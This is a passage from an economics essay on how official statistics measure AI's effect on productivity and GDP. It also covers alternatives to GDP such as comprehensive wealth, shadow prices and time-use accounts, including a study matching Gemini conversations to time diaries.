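Corrado agrees that official statistics change too slowly. The American industry accounts still group software publishers with newspaper and book publishers. She criticizes the new category for AI software more harshly than Coyle and Poquiz do, calling it "next to useless". It is unclear whether Microsoft Office becomes AI software when it gains an AI assistant. A small company's plug-in might qualify, but it would no longer do so if Microsoft bought the company and absorbed the product.

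Corrado disagrees about what the existing figures can show. Statisticians already count software as investment, including software that contains AI, and today's spending on software research reflects what firms expect AI to do. Economists have estimated the effects of steam, electricity and information technology by tracing the production and use of the relevant equipment, and she sees no reason why this method should fail for AI. When AI cuts an industry's costs, total factor productivity (TFP) rises, though the figure does not show how firms made the savings. Corrado would add statistics on business functions such as marketing and research, to show where AI is changing how firms organise themselves. She also sees bundling as an opportunity for price researchers to estimate what buyers pay for each feature.

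In work with three co-authors, Corrado attributes about half of the growth in American labour productivity outside farming between 2017 and 2024 to the production and use of software and software research. She presents this as evidence that AI has already had a very large effect. But the figure covers all software, including payroll systems and databases with no AI in them, and most of the period came before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. AI's share of software's contribution could be anything from almost none to most of it. Narrowing that range would require separating AI from other software, and Corrado explains why that is difficult.

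Her claim about TFP, like Schreyer's defence of the standard model of production, depends on statisticians measuring output correctly. In the example of the tenants' letters, statisticians would miss the gain unless their price index linked the two services.

### A small effect or an unmeasured one?

The Federal Reserve paper shows that the visible effects of AI have been uneven. Developers announced more than $1 trillion of new American data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024, according to 金融界. About half of the spending goes on imports, which GDP excludes, so $100 spent on a data centre adds only about $50 to GDP. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on aggregate productivity so far, though they expect larger ones later. They think the pickup in American productivity growth in recent years mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI.

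They completed most of the analysis in June 2026. Because they rely on official productivity figures, their result does not rule out benefits that those figures miss. Highfill and Samuels, at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, ask whether the statistics are lacking. They find in the agency's industry data that AI is associated with higher productivity and less use of labour. BEA's *Early Estimates of AI’s Economic Impact* stresses that these results are preliminary, and they are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

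A small effect is plausible because most firms use AI lightly. About 10 per cent of American workers use it every day at work. If each of them produced 10 per cent more as a result, total output would rise by 1 per cent. Spread over three years, that is about a third of a percentage point a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues report that executives at American firms perceive larger productivity gains from AI than the measured gains. Either the executives are too optimistic or the measures miss part of what their firms produce, and we cannot tell which from the survey alone.

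Direct counts of work would help to show whether AI has had little effect on output or the official figures have missed it. Researchers could record how many insurance claims or customer complaints a firm resolves per hour, how many mistakes it makes and how much of the customer's time each case takes. If those results improved as firms used more AI, but official real output stayed flat, the price indices would probably be wrong. If the direct counts stayed flat as well, the effect would really be small. Researchers could also compare industries that use AI to a similar extent but differ in how well statisticians can measure their output. Gains that appeared only in the well-measured industries would suggest that the official figures were missing gains elsewhere.

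The effect may also come late. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) find in *More than Just Plug & Play* that organisational capital, such as good management practices, is more closely associated with adopting AI in Britain than with adopting other technologies. A firm that has to retrain staff and reorganise work bears those costs before it benefits from AI, so its productivity may fall before it rises. Goldschlag cites a study of American manufacturers that found this pattern. For now, shallow use can explain most of the weak aggregate effect, and it remains unproven that statisticians are missing something large.

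The ONS is planning a separate account for AI. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, identifies product categories relevant to AI but says existing statistics are not detailed enough to isolate its full impact. The ONS still has to decide how to treat AI assets whose owners, users and equipment are in different countries. Because the new account will follow the principles of the national accounts, it should help measure spending and production but is unlikely to capture free use or the time people save.

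Even investment statistics need more detail. In the second quarter of 2026, British spending on plant and machinery almost matched its record. An ONS spokesperson in The Star's *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026) attributed the strength to computer hardware and government purchases of weapons. The economist Tera Allas concludes in *AI and growth* (2026) that official data suggest but do not confirm that AI has contributed to Britain's investment recovery.

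### Asking AI companies for data

AI companies hold detailed records of what people do with their products. Coyle told the Technology Policy Institute in December 2025 that sharing insights from such data should be part of the companies' "social license to operate". She wants to know what people and firms use AI for and what developers train their models to do well, particularly for uses such as health care and criminal justice. Anthropic and OpenAI have released some information about use. Coyle would prefer companies to share data with official agencies too, because outsiders cannot tell what a company has left out of its own reports. Coyle and Poquiz propose formal partnerships with standard, anonymised data feeds.

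The request arises because statistical agencies have less money and get fewer survey responses from businesses. Goldschlag puts response rates in the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey at about 10 to 15 per cent. In Britain, the ONS has published a plan to restore quality and confidence in its economic statistics. Coyle thinks agencies could save money by using AI to conduct surveys and check data, and by spending less on compiling the standard national accounts. Corrado has more reason to protect spending on the accounts, because her method depends on up-to-date GDP and TFP figures.

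Company data would also need careful interpretation. Counting queries would repeat the problem of counting bytes in telecoms, because a query that helps a doctor reach a diagnosis would count as much as one that rewrites a birthday message. And companies have little reason to disclose figures that make their products look marginal. Coyle admitted it would be "delusionally optimistic" to expect the private sector to solve the problem.

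### Why AI's share of GDP may shrink

In December 2026 Coyle argued in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* that even a complete count of spending on AI would eventually be a poor guide to its importance, because transformative technologies keep getting cheaper. She cites William Nordhaus's estimate that an hour of good reading light took three hours of work to earn in the mid-19th century and less than half a second by the late 20th. The price in working time fell more than 20,000-fold, but people do not use 20,000 times as much light. Electricity generation is now only about 2 per cent of British GDP, and printing 0.5 per cent. The modern economy could not exist without them, but they no longer drive its growth.

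If AI makes much cognitive work cheap and abundant, Coyle expects spending to shift towards whatever remains scarce. She predicts this will be human relationships, trust and handmade goods.

Her conclusion depends on how much more AI people use as its price falls. If the price drops by 90 per cent and use grows fivefold, spending on AI halves. If use grows twentyfold, spending doubles. The examples of light and print suggest that demand eventually stops keeping pace with falling prices, but AI can take on new kinds of work as it improves, so its share of GDP could rise for a long time first. 金融界 reports a projection from the Federal Reserve paper that investment related to data centres will exceed 2 per cent of American GDP by the end of 2027. If Coyle is right, AI's share of GDP will later shrink even as the rest of the economy comes to depend on it.

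## Comprehensive wealth and time use as alternatives

Coyle proposes two sets of accounts, one for a country's assets and one for how its people spend their time. She rejects three better-known ways of going beyond GDP: broadening it, surveying people's well-being, and publishing a dashboard of separate indicators.

A broader GDP such as GDP-B would include free services, but it would still measure only what people gain in a year. A country that felled its forests for timber could keep reporting growth until it had none left to cut.

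Well-being surveys often ask people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life. In a 2022 International Productivity Monitor article on time use, Coyle and Leonard Nakamura point out that the best possible life improves as medicine and technology advance, so average scores can stay flat while lives get better. They cite a study in which 87 per cent of students preferred their own birth date, around 1990, to one in 1950, although ladder scores suggest that well-being has not risen.

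Coyle objects to dashboards because their weights are hidden judgements. Suppose a country's health index rises by 2 points and its trust index falls by 3. With equal weights, the combined score falls by half a point, but if health counts for 70 per cent, it rises by half a point. If a dashboard has no weights, readers must choose their own, and they usually do so without stating them.

### The UN expert group's dashboard

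The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP nevertheless chose a dashboard. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposes 31 indicators, including healthy life expectancy, homicides, loneliness and the wealth share of the richest 1 per cent. Nearly half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect the data. However, the figures for several indicators arrive two to four years late.

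The group accepts that a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators improve and others get worse. It also wanted a few headline figures, but its members could not agree on any. They considered household income adjusted for inequality, and a version that also reduced the figure for poor health or a poor environment. The group calls equal weights, as in the UN's Human Development Index, "essentially arbitrary". Statistical methods of choosing weights leave the value judgements implicit, and it is hard to find out what weights the public would prefer.

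The group's difficulties support Coyle's criticism, and its report moves partway towards her alternative. In it, the group describes measuring several kinds of capital as "the most promising avenue" for understanding long-term progress, and asks statisticians to develop common guidelines for comprehensive wealth. According to the United Nations, member states held informal talks in June 2026 on the scope of an intergovernmental process.

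### Six kinds of capital

Comprehensive wealth covers six kinds of capital. The UN dashboard has indicators for five of them.

| Capital | Examples | UN indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | Roads, buildings, machines | Net capital stock |
| Human | Health, skills | Young people not in work, education or training; years of life lost to early death |
| Natural | Soil, water, minerals | Environmental assets |
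| Social | Trust between people | Share who say most people can be trusted |
| Institutional | Courts, civil service | Share with confidence in the civil service |
| Knowledge | Patents, data, ways of organising a firm | None of its own |

Coyle connects these assets with capabilities, the economist Amartya Sen's term for what people are able to do and be. Two people with the same income have different capabilities if only one lives near a good school and breathes clean air. Many of the assets that create such options are shared, so a household's income is a poor guide to them. But a national total does not show who can use the assets, since one excellent hospital in the capital could add as much to the total as clinics in every district.

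### Changes in wealth and sustainability

To combine the assets, economists multiply the change in each one by its shadow price, an estimate of what one more unit is worth to society:

Change in wealth = sum of (shadow price × change in quantity) across all assets

Kenneth Arrow, Partha Dasgupta and Karl-Göran Mäler explained how this sum relates to sustainability in a 2003 paper, *Evaluating Projects and Assessing Sustainable Development in Imperfect Economies*, which Schreyer cites in *Is the SNA Still Useful?*. In their account, the combined well-being of present and future generations depends on the assets a society has now and how it will use them. An asset's shadow price is how much one more unit would raise that well-being. For small changes, the sum therefore shows whether well-being is rising or falling, provided that nothing else affecting it has changed, and development is sustainable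 as long as the sum is not negative.

The method allows for governments and markets that use assets badly. For example, an extra barrel of oil has a low shadow price in a country whose rulers will steal the proceeds.

Suppose a country adds £100 billion of produced capital and £20 billion of human capital in a year, but loses forests and soil worth £150 billion. Its wealth falls by £30 billion, even if its GDP rises. If economists value the same forests and soil at £80 billion, its wealth rises by £40 billion.

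### Are shadow prices too uncertain?

Schreyer argues that putting shadow prices on trust, ecosystems or future environmental risks "stretches the limits of statistical feasibility". The example seems to support him, because changing one price turns a loss of wealth into a gain.

But economists do not need an exact price to know whether wealth rose or fell. The country's wealth falls if the natural loss is worth more than £120 billion. If credible estimates range from £80 billion to £150 billion, economists cannot tell whether the country became richer. A range of £130 billion to £400 billion leaves the size of the loss very uncertain, but every estimate in it implies a fall. Leaving nature out would mean valuing the loss at zero and reporting a gain of £120 billion. Statisticians could therefore publish the range of estimates along with the value at which the conclusion changes.

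Schreyer's objection is stronger for social capital. Foresters can count hectares, but a survey answer about trust has no natural unit, and nobody knows what a one-point fall is worth. The value of other assets may also already include some of the value of trust, for example if a firm is worth more because its customers trust it.

Market prices are only a partial guide even for natural resources. Coyle is alarmed by how much material people take from the earth, while Kling replies in Econlib that raw materials have been getting cheaper, which suggests that they are not running out. Falling prices are good evidence about the scarcity of copper but not about the forest around the mine, because copper buyers do not usually pay for lost habitat.

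The UN group worries about a different problem, a "sustainability mirage", in which growth in other kinds of capital hides the destruction of nature in the total. In the example, a country that prices its natural loss at £80 billion could report rising wealth every year as its forests disappear. In theory the shadow price should rise as forests become scarcer, and a 50 per cent increase would wipe out the gain, but statisticians may not know that a forest is close to collapse until it happens. So the group also includes greenhouse gas emissions and a biodiversity index in its dashboard. Such physical measures would be a sensible addition to Coyle's accounts, because a country cannot replace a stable climate with more roads.

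### Can institutions be added to other assets?

Kling agrees that all six kinds of capital matter for prosperity but doubts that anyone can simply add them up. A nation's institutions have a highly nonlinear effect on how productive its other assets are. For example, a factory is worth far less where courts do not enforce contracts.

To see how far this objection applies, suppose that well-being equals the quality of institutions multiplied by the amount of equipment. Institutions start at 1 and equipment at 100, so well-being is 100. One more unit of equipment adds 1 to well-being, so its shadow price is 1. Improving institutions by 0.01 also adds 1, so their shadow price is 100 per point.

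| | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 1 to 1.01 | 1 to 0.5 |
| Equipment | 100 to 101 | 100 to 150 |
| Change estimated from shadow prices | +2 | 0 |
| Actual change in well-being | +2.01 | −25 |

The sum is almost exactly right for small changes because the shadow price of institutions already reflects their effect on equipment. That price would be twice as high in a country with twice as much equipment. The method fails badly for large changes. Institutions lose half their quality and well-being falls by a quarter, but the sum does not change.

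Adding up the whole stock also leads to double counting. Institutions worth 100 and equipment worth 100 total 200, twice the actual level of well-being, because each asset gets full credit for what they produce together. Kling's objection therefore applies to totals of national wealth and to using the method after a coup or a financial collapse. It applies much less to estimates of how wealth changes in an ordinary year.

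Coyle responds to doubts about feasibility by noting that GDP was also hard to build. Its double-entry accounts came more than a decade after the first estimates. The comparison is fair for natural capital, where the UN group expects countries to adopt common guidelines over five to ten years. It is less convincing for trust, because the people who built GDP could start from actual payments, such as sales and wages.

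### The joint limit of time and money

Coyle's other proposal, time-use accounting, starts from a resource that nobody can accumulate. Gary Becker argued in 1965 that households combine goods with their own time, so that consumption has a full price:

Full price = money price + (hours needed × value of an hour)

People can turn time into money by working longer, so Becker treated the limits on time and money as one budget and valued an hour at the person's wage. For someone who earns £15 an hour, a three-hour cinema outing with a £10 ticket costs £55 in total, while watching three hours of free videos costs £45.

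Including leisure can change how countries compare. According to The Critic, the average European's standard of living is about two thirds of the average American's when measured by GDP per head. A measure that includes leisure, longevity and inequality narrows the gap to about 15 per cent.

Coyle and Nakamura divide the day into paid work, household production and leisure. Economists separate the last two with the third-party test, which goes back to Margaret Reid's work in the 1930s and counts an activity as production if the household could pay someone else to do it. Cooking dinner is therefore production, even when the cook enjoys it, while watching a film is leisure. The test does not measure how much the cook gains from the time spent cooking.

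A full account of time use needs to cover both the hours people spend and what they get out of them. Doing a routine task faster, such as paying a bill, is usually an improvement, but spending more time on childcare or intensive-care nursing may mean better care. Coyle and Nakamura want statistical agencies to regularly collect detailed time diaries, including what people do online, and to build experimental accounts from them.

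Valuing the hours is the hardest part. Becker used the wage, which assumes that people can choose their working hours freely and neither enjoy nor dislike their jobs. Someone who earns £15 an hour and also gets £3 worth of enjoyment from the work loses £18 in value by giving up an hour of it. Statisticians can instead use what it would cost to hire a household worker, but a parent may value an hour with a child at far more than a childminder's pay. Coyle and Nakamura warn that the true value may not lie between these two figures. They suggest asking people how much pay they would want for an extra hour in a "neutral" job, or how they feel during each activity. The second approach relies on the kind of self-reported scale that causes problems in well-being surveys, though diaries at least tie the answers to particular hours.

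### Valuing a form filled in at home

Suppose a household whose time is worth £15 an hour pays someone £60 to complete a government form. It then switches to completing the form itself, which takes two hours, and later uses a free AI service to complete it just as well in ten minutes.

| | Paid service | At home, without AI | At home, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household's time | None | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
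| Contribution to GDP | £60 | £0 | £0 |
| Household output valued by labour | £0 | £30 | £2.50 |
| Household output at the market price | £0 | £60 | £60 |
| Total cost to the household | £60 | £30 | £2.50 |

Valuing the form by the labour that goes into it makes household output fall by 92 per cent when AI reduces the time needed to complete it, although the household still has the same form. This method treats saved time as lost production, as do cost-based measures of public services. Valuing the form at its market price keeps output at £60 and raises output per hour from £30 to £360, correctly showing that the household produces the same form in less time.

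The £15 wage is still useful for estimating what the household gives up. AI cuts the household's total cost from £30 to £2.50, saving £27.50 worth of time. Time-use accounts therefore need a price for the form and a separate value for the hours.

Valuing a homemade form at the market price also has problems. A professional may catch mistakes that a chatbot misses, which would make the homemade form worth less than £60. If competition from AI pushes the price of the paid service down to £5, the current value of every homemade form also falls, so statisticians would have to keep using the old price to measure the volume of output.

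### Family care and the new SNA

Goodhart complains in The Critic that Coyle "surprisingly underplays" the productive work people do in families. He gives the example of a well-paid, middle-aged person who leaves a full-time job to look after an elderly relative. GDP loses part of the carer's output and the care home fees. But he says the relative is usually happier at home, and the state saves about £50,000 a year if it would otherwise have paid for the care.

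Goodhart's complaint is a fair criticism of the book's emphasis, but his example fits Coyle's framework well. Care passes the third-party test, and care-home fees offer a starting point for valuing it. Time-use accounts would also record what the carer gives up, which his example mostly leaves out. The family may gain while the carer loses leisure, sleep and professional skills. But diaries would need to record more than one activity at a time, because a carer may cook while watching a parent with dementia.

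The 2025 SNA's standard for unpaid household services is already a step towards such accounts, and Schreyer notes that the new rules also cover how people divide their time. The SNA recommends extended accounts that value unpaid services at the market prices of similar services, the better method in the example of the form. These accounts are separate from GDP, so the carer's work would still not count in the headline figure. They will also depend on how often countries run time-use surveys.

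### Comparing Gemini use with time diaries

In *AI, household time, and productivity*, Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) report that the time spent on most of the detailed activities recorded in the American Time Use Survey's diaries changed by only around five minutes a day over two decades. They hope that data from AI companies will reveal changes sooner.

The first large attempt is *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which analysed nearly 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. Its analysis of home use covers about 10 million conversations from the Gemini app and AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search. Software removed personal details, summarised the conversations, grouped similar ones and matched each group to a category in the American time-use survey, whose respondents describe everything they did in a full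 day. Coyle advised on the study and wrote a comment included in it.

More than 86 per cent of the conversations were unrelated to paid work. For the United States, the researchers compared each activity's share of non-work conversations with its share of people's time, excluding sleep.

| Activity | Share of conversations ÷ share of time |
|---|---|
| Government services and civic duties | Almost 20 |
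| Professional and personal care services | More than 7 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Shopping | Nearly 3 |
| Eating and drinking | About 1/18 |

People therefore turn to AI especially for paperwork and research. About half of the conversations about government services took place outside office hours. The ratio of 20 is less dramatic than it looks, because Americans spend so little time on government services that a small share of conversations is enough to produce it.

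The comparison does not show how much time AI saves, because it counts conversations rather than time, and the researchers could not see whether users finished what they were doing. The data also leave out people who don't use Google's AI, and the software may have put some conversations in the wrong category.

To value the benefits, Iscenko and colleagues had to assume how much time AI would save. Americans spend an average of 17.8 hours a week on household work that they could pay someone else to do. If AI saves 0.5 per cent of that, or about five minutes, and an hour is worth $12.02, each adult gains $56 a year and the country gains $14.9 billion. A saving of 5 per cent would be worth $149 billion. The summary also says that 30 minutes a week would be worth about $100 billion, but the same wage and population give about $83 billion.

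Direct evidence on time savings is only beginning to appear. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares Americans' web browsing around the time they use ChatGPT with that of similar people who do not use it. The results suggest that ChatGPT makes online chores more efficient and that people spend the time they save on leisure. Iscenko and colleagues cite an estimate from home browsing data that AI cuts the time some of these chores take by 43 to 64 per cent. If a household spends one hour a week on them, halving that time saves half an hour, or just under 3 per cent of its 17.8 hours. That makes the assumed range plausible for regular users, but not for the whole adult population, to which the national totals apply it.

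### Different indicators for different questions

Writing in Econlib, Kling was not persuaded by Coyle's claim that comprehensive wealth and time use together offer a "holistic approach" to progress. He suggested that economists should think harder about their questions, because different questions may need different indicators. People could then argue about what the indicators imply.

For many purposes he is right. A treasury forecasting tax receipts needs GDP, and a council that wants to know whether its online forms save residents time needs time-use diaries. Neither would learn much from an estimate of national wealth. Coyle's plan partly allows for this, since she proposes two sets of accounts rather than a single score.

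Separate indicators are less helpful when a decision affects several of them at once. Draining a wetland for a new road might shorten commutes and raise incomes but leave a town exposed to floods. A minister who sees only a list of effects still has to decide how much each one matters. If the minister has to publish a shadow price for the wetland, other people can at least challenge that value.
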